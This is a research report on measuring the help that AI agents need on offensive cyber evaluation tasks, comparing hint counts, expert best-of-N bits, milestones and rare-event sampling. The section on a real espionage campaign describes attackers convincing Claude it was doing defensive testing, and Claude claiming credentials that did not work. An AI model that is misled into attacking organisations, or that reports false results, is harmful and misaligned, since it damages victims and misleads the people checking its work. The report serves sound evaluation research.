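Counting every hint equally is easy to reproduce and ranks agents reasonably well when they all get the hints in the same order, but it doesn't show how much more help one agent needs than another.

Expert weights at least separate C from D, but experts can misjudge what an agent needs. In AgentCyberRange, a map of the network made almost no difference to how many machines the agents compromised, though many experts would probably have given it a high weight.

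Weights estimated from data avoid that mistake, but they require many runs and only hold for agents similar to the ones tested. A hint worth 40 points for one generation of models is worth nothing for the next if the newer models find the vulnerability unaided. Adding up the weights also assumes that a hint's value doesn't depend on earlier hints, but it often does. For example, a hint about the upload form may also reveal which server to attack, which makes an earlier hint about the server redundant.

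Records of ordinary hint-counting runs are also a poor source for these estimates, because only struggling agents get hints. Runs with hints may therefore succeed less often than runs without them, even if every hint helps. *Hints*, by Goldin, Koedinger and Aleven, describes this problem in tutoring software, where analyses of student records occasionally find implausible negative effects from hints.

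The same bias affects comparisons between hints. Suppose the first hint rescues 50 of 100 stuck runs and the second rescues 10 of the remaining 50. The second looks much less useful, but it was tried only on runs that the first couldn't rescue. To compare hints fairly, an evaluator would have to choose at random which hint each stuck run gets, with some runs getting only "continue".

### Hint counts in schools

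Psychologists have counted hints for decades. Campione and Brown (1985), in *Dynamic assessment*, worked on graduated prompting, in which an examiner gives standardised hints to a child who can't solve a problem alone. The aim is to measure how much instruction, and what kind, each child needs. One argument for testing with help is that children often fail ordinary tests because they misunderstand the instructions. Such a child might need only one hint, but would get the same mark on an ordinary test as a child who needed ten.

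Hint counts are more convincing if they predict something outside the test. Feng, Heffernan and Koedinger (2009) checked this with ASSISTments, an online system that tutors students on practice questions they can't answer alone, in *Addressing The Assessment Challenge In An Online System*. They used records of the help students needed, including hints and repeated attempts, to predict scores on a later state mathematics test. These predictions were better than ones based only on whether students had answered correctly. But because of the tutoring, the students who got help also spent longer on the test than those in the comparison, which could explain part of the advantage.

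This is encouraging for tests of AI agents because it suggests that the amount of help needed contains information that pass/fail results leave out. The equivalent check would be whether agents that need fewer hints on tasks they can't solve alone also solve more tasks unaided elsewhere.

A child may learn from a hint and use it on the next problem, and some researchers also measure this transfer. An agent, however, usually starts each run with no memory of the last one, so its hint count reflects only what it lacked on that task.

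Some researchers record the type of hint as well as the number. *Dynamic Testing of Instructional Needs* (2025) reports both for 66 children, aged about 11 on average, and compares them with teachers' estimates of how much instruction each child needs. The equivalent for agents would be to report "three reminders" or "one reminder and two technical facts". This would distinguish agent C from agent D without anyone having to decide how many reminders a vulnerability is worth.

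### Counting human interventions

Some researchers have no list of hints and count how often a person steps in. Huang and colleagues did this on 14 practice machines, each with 8 to 22 subtasks. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash as chatbots, along with three GPT-4-based systems that split the work between several components. For each type of task, they recorded how many user interactions and human interventions occurred, and a "knowledge level" from 1 (basic) to 3 (expert).

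The table adds up their counts over seven task types. The last two columns give the paper's reported overall share of subtasks completed and the average of its rates for the seven types.

| System | Interactions | Interventions | Completed (overall) | Completed (average by type) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PenHeal | 79 | 5 | 52.1% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 23 | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Gemini | 80 | 27 | 35.9% | 35.9% |
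| Claude | 98 | 29 | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| PentestGPT | 89 | 34 | 41.2% | 68.6% |
| AutoAttacker | 78 | 49 | 25.9% | 46.3% |

The two completion rates are identical for the three chatbots but differ by 20 to 27 points for the other systems, enough to move PenHeal from third place to first. So it's hard to say how well the intervention counts reflect ability. AutoAttacker needed the most interventions and did badly by either measure, but the other systems' counts are only loosely related to their performance.

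A low count can mean that nobody helped the failing runs. Gemini had slightly fewer interventions than Claude but completed only about half as much. Ten of Gemini's 27 interventions came from attacks on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts on a company network. On the other types of task, Gemini had 17 interventions to Claude's 29, although it never did better than Claude and usually did much worse. The man-in-the-middle attacks are the extreme case, with no interventions and no successes for any system.

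The totals also give every intervention the same weight, whether the person fixed a typo or supplied the crucial step in the attack. The knowledge level, which could in principle serve as an expert weight, is nearly the same for all six systems on any given type of task, so it seems to reflect the task more than the help given.

The total also depends on which messages count as interventions. In one of the paper's examples, the user tells the model to list a web server's settings, and then to read the flag by running a command on the server. This report defines choosing the agent's next step as help, even if the researchers recorded those messages only as interactions. But if we counted every interaction as help, AutoAttacker would seem to need the least and GPT-4 the most, which is roughly the reverse of how well they did.

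### When the human only runs the commands

Some human involvement isn't help. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) notes that early systems such as PentestGPT could only produce text, so a person had to run the commands and report the results.

Lovelace and colleagues tested this older version of PentestGPT with the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and a newer, autonomous version with Claude Opus 4.8. They don't count the human operator's work in the older version as help. The operator ran the commands the system proposed and returned the full output, but didn't choose actions, correct the model or change the plan.

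In its one run on a machine called Bob, the older version went through 32 rounds of reasoning, and the operator ran commands between them. The newer version needed no operator. Counting every human action would make it seem that the help needed had fallen from dozens of interventions to none, but neither version got any help. They differed in how much they completed. The newer version solved Bob in every run that counted, while the older one completed only 7 of the 14 subtasks.

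Even an operator who only runs commands can help by accident. When a step needed a graphical interface, the operator described the screen and had to decide what to mention. The operator could also stop a command after 30 minutes, or sooner if its output showed that it kept failing, and told the system why. The researchers allowed early stops only because of a command's output, not because the plan looked bad, which should have kept the accidental help small.

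### Four to six decisions in a real attack

Anthropic has also estimated how often humans intervened in a real attack. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the work and that humans stepped in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign".

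This doesn't mean Claude needed help four to six times. According to Anthropic's full report, the humans chose the targets, approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen credentials, and decided which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Approval doesn't give the agent any information about how to break in. Claude might have done just as well without it, but there was no run without the humans to compare against.

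A spy agency may want a person to approve every break-in, however capable its AI agents are, so the number of human interventions might never reach zero. The number could also fall without any improvement in AI if attackers became more willing to take risks.

In other ways, the estimate probably leaves out help that Claude needed. Before the attacks began, the humans built software that broke each operation into small technical tasks, and they convinced Claude that it was doing defensive testing. Claude also sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. The estimate doesn't separate catching a false claim, which gives the agent real help, from approving a correct finding, which may give none.

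To measure the help needed, someone would have to repeat the same attack with and without each kind of human input. That is possible on a cyber range, but not with records of a crime.

### Does "keep going" count as help?

Agents sometimes stop before they run out of budget. When Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex, the model often gave up or asked for hints, despite instructions not to. OpenAI reports that Irregular then resumed the run, with a limit of 1,000 turns per challenge. The model averaged 86% on simulated network attacks, 72% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 53% on evading detection. These averages don't separate resumed runs from the rest, so we can't tell how many successes depended on resuming.

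Resuming a run gives the agent no task-specific information, so it isn't help as defined here. An attacker could automate it with a few lines of code. Counting each restart as a hint would make an agent that gives up easily look as if it lacked knowledge. But ignoring restarts would hide the difference between an agent that finishes by itself and one that needs ten restarts. It would be best to report hints and restarts separately, for example as "no hints, ten restarts".

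A nudge can carry some information if the evaluator sends it only when the agent is wrong, because an agent that believes it has finished then learns that it hasn't. This matters little in a CTF task, where the agent knows there is a flag and can usually tell whether it has found it. It matters more if the goal is vague, such as finding any serious vulnerability in a program that may not have one.

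General advice is harder to classify. Lovelace and colleagues also ran the newer version of PentestGPT three times on a longer task called Enigma, using Claude Opus 5. In all three runs, the agent reached the limit of 60 decisions without gaining full control of the machine. It spent nearly all its effort exploring and testing, and the final records of two runs contain no attempt to exploit anything. A message such as "pick the most promising weakness and try to exploit it" contains no facts about the target, but it could well have changed the result.

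A message to the agent should count as a hint if a person sends it after reading the transcript and seeing what went wrong. If the agent's software sends the same message automatically after every 20 decisions, on every task, the message is part of the agent, and a success that follows is unaided.

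## How is expert help converted into bits, and do the bits predict unaided success?

A hint count depends on what the evaluator decides to write. In expert best-of-N, which Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, the expert instead only chooses among actions the agent has proposed. A formula converts each choice into bits, then converts the total into an estimate of how often the agent would succeed without help.

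### Choosing from the agent's own proposals

As Højmark and colleagues describe the procedure, every step of a run has four parts:

1. The model writes N alternative next messages, such as N commands with the reasoning behind them.
2. The evaluator sorts them by the probability the model gives to each whole message, with the most probable first.
3. An expert reads down the list and picks the first one they expect to make progress.
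4. The agent carries out that action, and the cycle starts again from the result.

For example, agent A in the invented range might first propose ten more network scans, then propose opening the settings file that contains the credential it usually overlooks. The expert picks this eleventh proposal.

The expert can only pick actions the agent proposes, so the agent could have taken each chosen action by itself, at least occasionally. This is why the amount of help might predict unaided success. The number of written hints has no such link to unaided success, because a hint can contain a fact the agent would never have found or guessed.

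### From a place in the list to bits

In information theory, learning that an event of probability p has happened provides −log₂ p bits. The result of a fair coin toss provides one bit, and an event with a 1 in 8 chance provides three. To apply this to the expert's choice, Phuong and colleagues assumed that the expert picks proposal i in the list with probability 1/(i(i+1)), which is 1/2 for the top proposal, then 1/6, 1/12 and so on.

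These probabilities add up to one. Each equals 1/i − 1/(i+1), so the sum is (1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + (1/3 − 1/4) and so on, and everything after the initial 1 cancels. Proposal i has probability 1/(i(i+1)), so picking it takes log₂(i(i+1)) bits.

Suppose a run takes five steps and the expert picks proposals 1, 1, 3, 1 and 2:

| Step | Proposal picked | Assumed probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
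| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/12 | 3.585 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1/6 | 2.585 |
| Whole run | | 1/576 | 9.17 |

The estimated chance of unaided success is 2 to the power of minus the number of bits. Here that is 2^−9.17, or 1 in 576, which is also the product of the five probabilities.

Information theory doesn't require this set of probabilities. Højmark and colleagues call it a reasonable choice because it assigns more bits to later picks and spreads the probability more widely than the obvious alternative, 1/2^i. The top proposal counts as one bit under both, but the tenth would count as 10 bits under the alternative instead of 6.8.

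Very different runs can have almost the same total. In the made-up comparison of agents A and B, agent A needed seven expert bits. That total could have come from an expert picking the eleventh proposal once (7.04 bits) or the top proposal seven times (7 bits). In the first case the expert got the agent past an obstacle, while in the second the expert only agreed with the agent.

A message's place in the list also depends on its length, because its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A 20-token command has a 12% probability if each token has a 90% probability. A 200-token exploit script has a 1.8% probability even if each token has a 98% probability. Long scripts therefore tend to come late in the list and take more bits, whether or not they are hard for the agent to write.

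Experts can also disagree about what counts as progress. One might accept another port scan, ranked first on the list, while a stricter expert might choose a targeted command ranked fourth. Those choices imply probabilities of 1/2 and 1/20, a tenfold difference on a single step.

### What evaluators try before and after expert help

Expert best-of-N takes a lot of an expert's time, so Phuong and colleagues intended it for tasks on which less demanding methods give no usable estimate. Evaluators first run the agent on the full task and report the share of runs that succeed. If none succeed, they use the milestone method, which multiplies the agent's success rates on the individual milestones, measured from prepared starting states. They bring in the expert only for milestones the agent never passes.

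One estimate can therefore combine several methods. Suppose agent A finds the service in 90% of trials and reaches the file in 50% of trials that start with the credential, but never obtains the credential unless an expert picks its eleventh proposal. The estimate is 0.9 × 1/132 × 0.5, or about 1 in 293. The factor of 1/132 comes from the expert's pick and accounts for nearly all of the difficulty.

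If expert help fails too, evaluators can calculate the probability that the model would have written the golden solution word for word. They feed the model the solution, along with the outputs of the earlier commands, and multiply the probabilities it assigns to the tokens of each action. The result is practically always above zero, even if the agent never succeeds at anything.

This golden-solution probability is a lower bound on the solve rate, because the agent could also succeed by another route or by writing the same solution differently. An agent that usually succeeds could easily have a negligible golden-solution probability. If a solution has 200 tokens and the model gives each a 90% probability, the whole solution's probability is about 1 in 1.4 billion. The calculation also includes the written reasoning between commands, which an agent could phrase in many ways without changing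 what it does.

### Milestones and unplanned routes

The milestone method estimates the solve rate more precisely with the same amount of computing. Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent has a 1 in 20 chance of passing each, for an overall solve rate of 1 in 400. Out of 100 full runs, about 95 fail at the first milestone and provide no information about the second. Running 100 trials of each milestone takes about as much computing, and in a simulation of this case the variance of the estimate was about 9.5 times lower than with full runs. Højmark and colleagues also show mathematically that splitting a task into necessary milestones never raises the variance.

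Their ten-task experiment showed that the word "necessary" matters. They ran GPT-4o on six of the tasks and the weaker GPT-3.5 on four, with 100 full runs of each task and 100 trials of each milestone. They started trials of later milestones from randomly chosen runs in which the agent had passed the previous milestone. They then graded the full runs in two ways.

Under the strict rule, a run counted as solved only if the agent submitted the correct value for every milestone in the right order. The actual solve rate under this rule fell inside the milestone estimate's 97.5% confidence interval for nine of the ten tasks. The underestimates described earlier appeared when only the final answer had to be correct. In a scavenger hunt through folders of puzzles, the milestone estimate was 39%, while the actual solve rate was 46% under the strict rule and 79% on the final answer alone.

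Agents got around the milestones in several ways. One milestone had only 12 possible answers, so an agent that had failed the earlier ones still had a 1 in 12 chance of guessing it. In a maths problem, the researchers expected a speed in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour. Hacking offers many more ways around milestones, and no list of them would have included the leaked key that GPT-5.3-Codex used in EDR Evasion.

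Only one task missed under the strict rule, and the cause was the starting state. GPT-3.5 had to edit a short program, run it, and edit it again based on the output. It passed the first milestone in only seven of 100 trials, and its solutions were poor, which made the next step harder. Continuing from these solutions gave an estimate of 0.1%, compared with an actual 1%. Continuing from a human-written solution gave an estimate of 4.3%, about 40 times as high.

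Multiplying milestone success rates can also give the wrong solve rate when a single factor decides several milestones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which a hidden variable makes every attempt in a run succeed or every attempt fail. If 10% of runs succeed, testing two milestones separately gives 10% for each, and multiplying gives 1%, but the true solve rate is 10%. An agent might behave like this if it settles on one approach early and that approach works either throughout or not at all. Expert best-of-N also multiplies across steps, so it has the same weakness.

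### A task solved 96% of the time

Højmark and colleagues then tried expert best-of-N on the same ten tasks, with three runs per task and 16 proposals at each step. The table compares the results with the solve rates on the final answer.

| Task | Solve rate | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated doubling | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% |
| Food sales | 95% | 76.9% | 5.5% |
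| Freon volume | 91% | 55.6% | 0.2% |
| Scavenger hunt | 79% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| Collatz sequence | 76% | 66.6% | 13.8% |
| Secret Santa | 48% | 31.7% | 1.7% |
| Debugging | 40% | 36.4% | 5.0% |
| Fibonacci square | 29% | 24.8% | 1.7% |
| Marathon pace | 25% | 17.6% | Below 0.05% |
| Script editing | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

Expert best-of-N underestimated the agent's solve rate on every task, usually by more than a factor of ten. It also ranked the tasks poorly. Its estimate for repeated doubling, which the agent solved 96% of the time, was half its estimate for script editing, which the agent solved 3% of the time. Across the ten tasks, the rank correlation between the estimates and the solve rates was about 0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The milestone method's estimates were also too low, but their rank correlation was 0.95, so the tasks were in nearly the right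 order.

The doubling task shows what went wrong. The agent submits the number 1, then keeps doubling it and submitting the result, for eight milestones in all. Choosing the agent's top proposal eight times counts as eight bits of help, which translates to a 1/256, or 0.4%, chance of unaided success. That matches the estimate, so the expert probably accepted the agent's top proposal at every step and contributed nothing.

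This is strong evidence against treating 2^−bits as a solve rate, at least on ordinary tasks. It is less informative about the most important case for hacking tests, when evaluators turn to expert help because the agent never succeeds alone, because the solve rates in this experiment ranged from 3% to 96%. Each task was also tested with only one model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the better of two agents on the same task is the one that needs fewer bits.

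### Adding steps that anyone could do

Højmark and colleagues argue that no formula can turn the bits into accurate solve rates. Suppose an easy task takes 2 bits and has a solve rate of 90%, and a hard one takes 12 bits and has a solve rate of 0.1%. Now add ten trivial steps to the easy task, such as printing "hello world" after finding a bug. The agent almost never fails these, so the solve rate stays close to 90%. But even the top proposal adds one bit, so the ten steps raise the total to at least 12. If the total is exactly 12, the two tasks have the same number of bits but very different solve rates, so no function of the bits can give both rates.

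The argument is correct for the DeepMind formula, and the problem is large. Agents in the experiment could send up to 30 messages. If an expert accepts the top proposal 30 times, the estimated chance of unaided success is about one in a billion, even for an agent that succeeds every time. Recent cyber tests allow much longer runs. Irregular, for example, gave GPT-5.3-Codex 1,000 turns per challenge. After 100 steps, the estimate can't be higher than 1 in 10^30.

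The researchers doubt that a different set of probabilities would fully solve the problem. If the formula gave the top proposal a probability of 99% instead of 50%, a trivial step would add only 0.0145 bits, but 69 of them would still add up to one bit. The same problem arises with any formula that adds a fixed, nonzero number of bits for the top proposal, however small.

We could subtract one bit from every pick, so that picking the top proposal counts as zero bits and trivial steps add nothing to the total. However, an expert picks the top proposal both when all 16 would work and when it is the only one that would. In the first case the agent needs no help, but in the second it would often have chosen badly by itself. Both cases would count as zero bits, because a proposal's place in the list doesn't show how many of the others would have worked.

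A bit measure can avoid the argument by using that missing information. For example, it could score a step as −log₂ of the share of proposals that would make progress. With 16 proposals, the step scores zero bits if all of them would make progress and four bits if only one would. The argument therefore rules out measures that assign a fixed number of bits to each place in the list, but not this kind of measure or one that evaluators define by the change in solve rate after a hint.

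Each trivial step adds the same number of bits for every agent, so the DeepMind formula can still compare agents on one task, but only if they take similar numbers of steps. If one agent writes scripts and finishes in 4 messages while another enters single commands and takes 12, an expert who accepts every top proposal will record 4 bits for the first and 12 for the second. Their estimated chances of unaided success would differ 256-fold, though neither agent needed any help. An evaluator who reports expert bits should at least report the number of steps too.

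### What weight should a pick have?

Højmark and colleagues also explain the error through importance sampling, a standard way of estimating the probability of rare events. The method samples from an altered process in which the event is common, then gives each occurrence a smaller weight to compensate. The correct weight is p/q, where p is the outcome's probability in the original process and q is its probability in the altered one. If an event has a probability of 1/1,000 and the altered process raises it to 1/2, each occurrence gets a weight of 1/500. Half the samples contain the event, so the average over all samples is 1/1,000, the original probability.

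The original process is the agent alone, and the altered process is the agent with an expert. If 30% of the agent's possible proposals would make progress and the expert always finds one of them, the expert makes each of those proposals more than three times as likely, and the correct weight is 0.3. If every proposal would make progress, the correct weight is 1. But 1/(i(i+1)) is never more than 1/2, so the method underestimates the weight of easy steps.

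A simplified case shows how the error depends on difficulty. Assume that each proposal has the same chance of making progress, that the order of the proposals is unrelated to their usefulness, and that any action that doesn't make progress causes the run to fail. The correct weight is then the chance that a proposal makes progress. We can calculate the average weight the DeepMind formula would give for an unlimited list, and for a list of 16 proposals when the evaluator excludes runs in which none of them helps.

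| Correct weight | Average weight, unlimited list | Average weight, 16 proposals, failed runs left out |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 10% | 8.3% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.96% | 6.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.099% | 5.9% |

With an unlimited list, the formula is off by a factor of two on trivial steps but nearly right on hard ones, so the underestimate for a whole task comes mostly from its easy steps. In the experiment, the estimate was closest for script editing, the hardest task, where it was too low by a factor of about four. For repeated doubling, it was more than 200 times too low. These results fit the explanation, but one hard task is very little evidence.

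The last column matters more for tasks that agents never solve. Højmark and colleagues left out failed expert runs because a probability of zero would mean infinitely many bits. On a step where 1% of proposals make progress, a list of 16 contains no useful proposal 85% of the time. The few runs that get past the step found a useful action unusually early, so the average weight is six times too high. On a step where 0.1% of proposals make progress, it is 59 times too high, so the two steps look almost equally difficult.

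Expert best-of-N thus has a floor effect of its own. The difference between these steps shows up in the share of expert runs that fail (85% for one and 98% for the other). Evaluators could recover this difference by counting each failure as a probability of zero and averaging probabilities rather than bits. In the simplified case, the averages would be 0.93% and 0.094%, close to the correct values.

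Expert bits greatly underestimate the solve rate on a long task full of easy steps, but they can overestimate it on a short task with one very hard step. Overestimating is the more dangerous error in a safety test. The importance-sampling explanation covers both errors, since in both cases the weight isn't p/q.

Correct weights wouldn't make up for the expert's mistakes. If the agent would sometimes succeed by a route that the expert considers a dead end, the expert never picks that route, so those successes are missing from the sample and no weighting can account for them.

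### Counting the useful proposals

Højmark's team proposed an alternative, the Expert Completion Ratio. The agent again writes N proposals, but the expert counts how many would make progress before picking the best. The share that would make progress serves as the success rate for that step, and multiplying the rates for all steps gives the task's estimated success rate. If 5, 10 and 2 out of 10 proposals would make progress at three steps, the estimate is 0.5 × 1 × 0.2, or 10%. The actual calculation adjusts each rate slightly, so that ten out of ten counts as 99.8%. The evaluator keeps duplicate proposals because an action that appears six times in ten is one the agent would often take without help.

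With the new method, trivial steps barely lower the estimated solve rate. Its estimate for the doubling task was 98.4%, compared with 0.4% under the old method. The formula gives exactly 98.4% if all ten proposals make progress at each of eight steps. Across the ten tasks, with three runs each and ten proposals per step, the rank correlation between estimated and actual solve rates is about 0.77, which is much better than expert best-of-N but not as good as milestones. Eight of the ten estimates were too low. The largest error was on freon volume, a set of refrigerant gas calculations, which the agent solved 91% of the time against an estimate of 24%.

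One likely reason is the assumption that an agent never recovers from a proposal that makes no progress. An agent that enters a useless command can often read the error message and try something else. If three in ten proposals would work and the agent has five independent tries, its chance of getting past the step is 83%, not the 30% it would be with a single try. The error from this assumption will probably grow as models get better at correcting their mistakes. It matters less where a mistake is final, for example in a range that blocks the agent after too many alerts.

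The method also assumes that the steps after the expert's pick are as hard as they would have been after any other useful proposal. Those steps are probably easier because the expert picks the best proposal, which raises the estimate. Choosing at random among the useful proposals would remove this bias. The average estimate would then equal the true solve rate, provided that proposals without progress never led to success and failed runs counted as zero.

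But random choice wouldn't make rare actions easier to find. If one proposal in a thousand would get past a step, an evaluator needs about a thousand proposals to see one that does, with or without an expert. With an expert, the evaluator doesn't have to repeat the rest of the task for each proposal, but the expert has to judge every one. Three runs of 30 steps, with ten proposals per step, would require 900 judgements for one task.

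The team had not tried the method on tasks with very low solve rates, where an accurate estimate would be most useful. They considered only full runs reliable enough for critical decisions.

### Repairs without an expert

The OpenAI, NIST and AgentCyberRange results discussed earlier don't include expert bits. Højmark and colleagues recommended that researchers draw on established methods for sampling rare events, and several teams applied these to language models in 2026. Their methods estimate the probability of a rare outcome directly and don't need an expert to choose the model's actions.

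Højmark and colleagues named weighted ensemble sampling, which came from physical simulations, as one method. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) adapted it to text in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They generate many responses in parallel and pause at intervals to sort the unfinished ones into groups. They then copy responses from small, promising groups and drop some from large ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

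Suppose an evaluator starts 100 runs on the invented range, each with a weight of 1%, and five of them find the service. The evaluator replaces these five with 50 copies weighted 0.1% each, and reduces the other 95 to 50 runs weighted 1.9% each. If three of the copies then reach the file and no other run does, the estimated solve rate is 0.3%.

The researchers prove that the estimate is correct on average however one groups the responses, and that poor grouping only makes it noisier. This would fix the main problem with milestones, because a run that reached the file without finding the service would still count, at its weight of 1.9%. An expert could group the runs by how promising they look, and a wrong judgement would waste computing time without biasing the result.

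So far the evidence comes from single responses, such as rare toxic stories, rather than from agents. An evaluator of hacking agents would have to copy the state of every machine in the range along with the agent's record, which takes far more resources than copying text.

The milestone method resembles subset simulation, an older engineering method that breaks a rare failure into a series of less rare events. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies subset simulation to prompts and responses, choosing the intermediate events during sampling based on the severity of the responses. Evaluators then don't have to guess the milestones in advance, but they need a score that rises as the agent gets closer to the goal. On a hacking task, this score might be the number of machines the agent controls, although an agent can take over several machines without getting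 closer to the goal.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) does importance sampling with the correct weights. The altered process is a copy of the model, trained to produce the rare event more often. Both the original and the copy give a probability for every token, so the weight p/q can be calculated exactly, which is impossible with a human expert. The paper tests the method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million in the most easily checked setting, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain repetition, even when training the copy is counted.

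The models were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Long runs are a further difficulty. Yang and colleagues point out that the weight of a whole output is the product of its tokens' weights, so small differences between the two models compound and make the estimates very unstable. If the token weights were 20% higher at each of 50 points in one run than in another, the first run would count about 9,000 times as much. A hacking run can contain many thousands of tokens, so a few runs could easily dominate the estimate.

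Better sampling can distinguish an agent that solves a task once in a million attempts from one that solves it once in a thousand, but it can't rank agents that lack a fact they can't find or guess. Expert best-of-N can't rank them either, because an agent without the password, for example, would never propose it for the expert to pick.

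## Can help be measured by its length or by the search it saves?

Expert bits cover only help that the agent could have proposed on its own. For any other hint, an evaluator can measure its size, or estimate how much searching, failure or computing it saves the agent. Size is much easier to measure but a poor guide to how much the hint helps.

### Counting tokens

Counting the tokens in a hint takes no expert judgement. The evaluator only has to use the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) throughout, because models split text differently. But under this measure, a decisive fact and a vague suggestion of the same length count as equal help.

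Binary Exploitation, one of the 15 scenarios OpenAI used to test GPT-5.3-Codex, is an extreme case. The agent has to notice that an internal web server is running a modified program, find a copy of the program, work out from the compiled code how it operates, and exploit it to run commands on the server. Earlier models solved the scenario only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses that the exploit needed, but GPT-5.3-Codex solved it without them.

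OpenAI's plan for Online Retailer didn't raise any model's solve rate above zero in April 2025, although it did help models reach more milestones. By token count, the plan would still be a greater help than a memory address such as 0x4012f6, because a plan for a whole attack takes many more tokens than the handful in an address.

A hint's length may affect whether a model uses it well. *Creativity or Brute Force?* (2025) describes a logic puzzle with one very long clue that rules out most of the candidates. A human solution starts with that clue, while one by OpenAI's o3 leaves it until last and so considers many more candidates. The researchers suspect that o3 put the clue off because it was long.

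### Revealing part of the solution

Dividing a hint's length by the length of the golden solution gives a scale from 0 to 100%, which at least accounts for some tasks having longer solutions than others. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tried this on maths problems and expert-level exam questions. They removed the final answer from each worked solution and revealed the rest in steps of 10%. In one version they showed the model the beginning of the solution, and in the other they showed it the whole solution with some words hidden at random.

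Scores rose smoothly in both versions. With random words hidden, they climbed steadily as the model saw more of the solution, but when it saw only the beginning, they barely changed until it had most of the solution. Showing 50% of a solution can therefore help by different amounts depending on which parts are shown, even for one model on one problem.

The partial solutions worked well for telling weak models apart. The researchers chose seven models that solve between 0.06% and 0.81% of problems from AIME, a US maths competition, and established their true order with 4,096 unaided attempts per problem. One attempt per problem, with varying amounts of the solution provided, recovered that order about as well as five unaided attempts. This is good evidence that help can reveal differences between models that almost always fail, although the test used single questions rather than agent tasks.

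The share of the solution that gave the most accurate ranking varied by test. It was 70% on AIME, where revealing the whole solution made the ranking much less accurate, but 100% on the exam questions. Some models were also too weak to benefit much. In one family, all but the largest models scored at most 12% on school-level maths problems even when shown the full solution without the answer.

Giving a model more of the solution can also help it less. In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) split a reasoning model's long solutions into episodes, which end where the model stops to check itself. They then gave a less deliberate model the first episode, the first two, and so on. Once a hint worked, every longer hint also worked on only 25–32% of problems. On the rest, the model failed with at least one longer hint. The researchers conclude that a few key steps matter more than length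 and that extra text can distract the model.

Some of these reversals could be luck. An agent with a 5% chance of success at every hint length has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once if an evaluator tries 25 lengths once each. The evaluator could then mistake the shortest successful hint for the help the agent needs, even though the hints did nothing. Requiring success in, say, at least half of several runs at each length would largely prevent this.

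The measured amount of help also depends on the unit. In Fan and colleagues' tests, the model needed 27.5% of the episodes but only 11.9% of the tokens. The task itself may also change at the top of the scale, where the model gets a full solution. When *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) trains models on maths, it prompts them to complete partial solutions but to verify full ones.

### Completing steps for the agent

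On a hacking task, an evaluator can carry out the first steps of the golden solution, let the agent continue from there, and measure help by the number of steps the agent no longer has to do. The drawback is that the evaluator has to complete the steps in order. Suppose an agent can do everything in Online Retailer except step 4, which is running its own commands on the web server. The agent would have to start after step 4, so the evaluator would record four steps of help when the agent needed only one.

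Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, used software tests to choose where a weaker model should take over from a stronger one. They replayed successful runs by strong coding agents, running the software's tests after every change to the code. They treated the first change that made the tests pass as the decisive step and started weaker models just before it.

The weaker models were ten base models, which had not yet been trained to work as agents. They almost never completed such tasks from the start. The researchers started the models at the decisive step and measured how often at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. Ranking the models by this rate gave almost the same order as ranking their fully trained versions by their scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The rank correlation was 0.988, which corresponds to one neighbouring pair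 of models in the wrong order.

As with the partial maths solutions, help produced a useful ranking where unaided success was close to zero. But every model got the same help, so the experiment is better evidence for giving a well-chosen fixed amount of help than for measuring help by counting steps. The team also measured how much probability each base model assigned to the strong agent's actions, and the results suggest that steps are far from equal. The average over all steps had a rank correlation of 0.915 with the trained models' scores, while the decisive step alone had a correlation of 0.964.

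The value of a completed step can also depend on who completed it. *Reach or Solve?* (2026) describes tests in which one version of an agent reaches a state and another continues from an exact copy of it. The researchers compared a version trained by imitation with one trained by trial and error. The second was better at finishing tasks, and its advantage was larger when it started from states it had reached itself.

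### Bits of search

We can avoid some of these problems by measuring how much a hint narrows the search. A hint that narrows N equally likely candidates down to M supplies log₂(N/M) bits. Naming the one vulnerable host among 64 supplies six bits. Naming a group of eight that contains it supplies three bits, and then naming the host within the group supplies the other three. Splitting one hint into two this way doesn't change the total number of bits, though it would change a count of hints.

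It is hard to decide which candidates to count. A program of one megabyte has about a million possible addresses, so one address counts as 20 bits. But if an experienced attacker would consider only the starting points of the program's 200 functions, the same address counts as 7.6 bits. Many hints, such as an explanation of how to get a program past an upload filter, have no natural list of candidates.

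Candidates are also rarely equally likely. If a machine called "backup" has a 50% chance of being the vulnerable one, naming it provides −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit, even in a network of 64 machines. Someone has to estimate these probabilities, and a security expert's estimates might differ greatly from the agent's.

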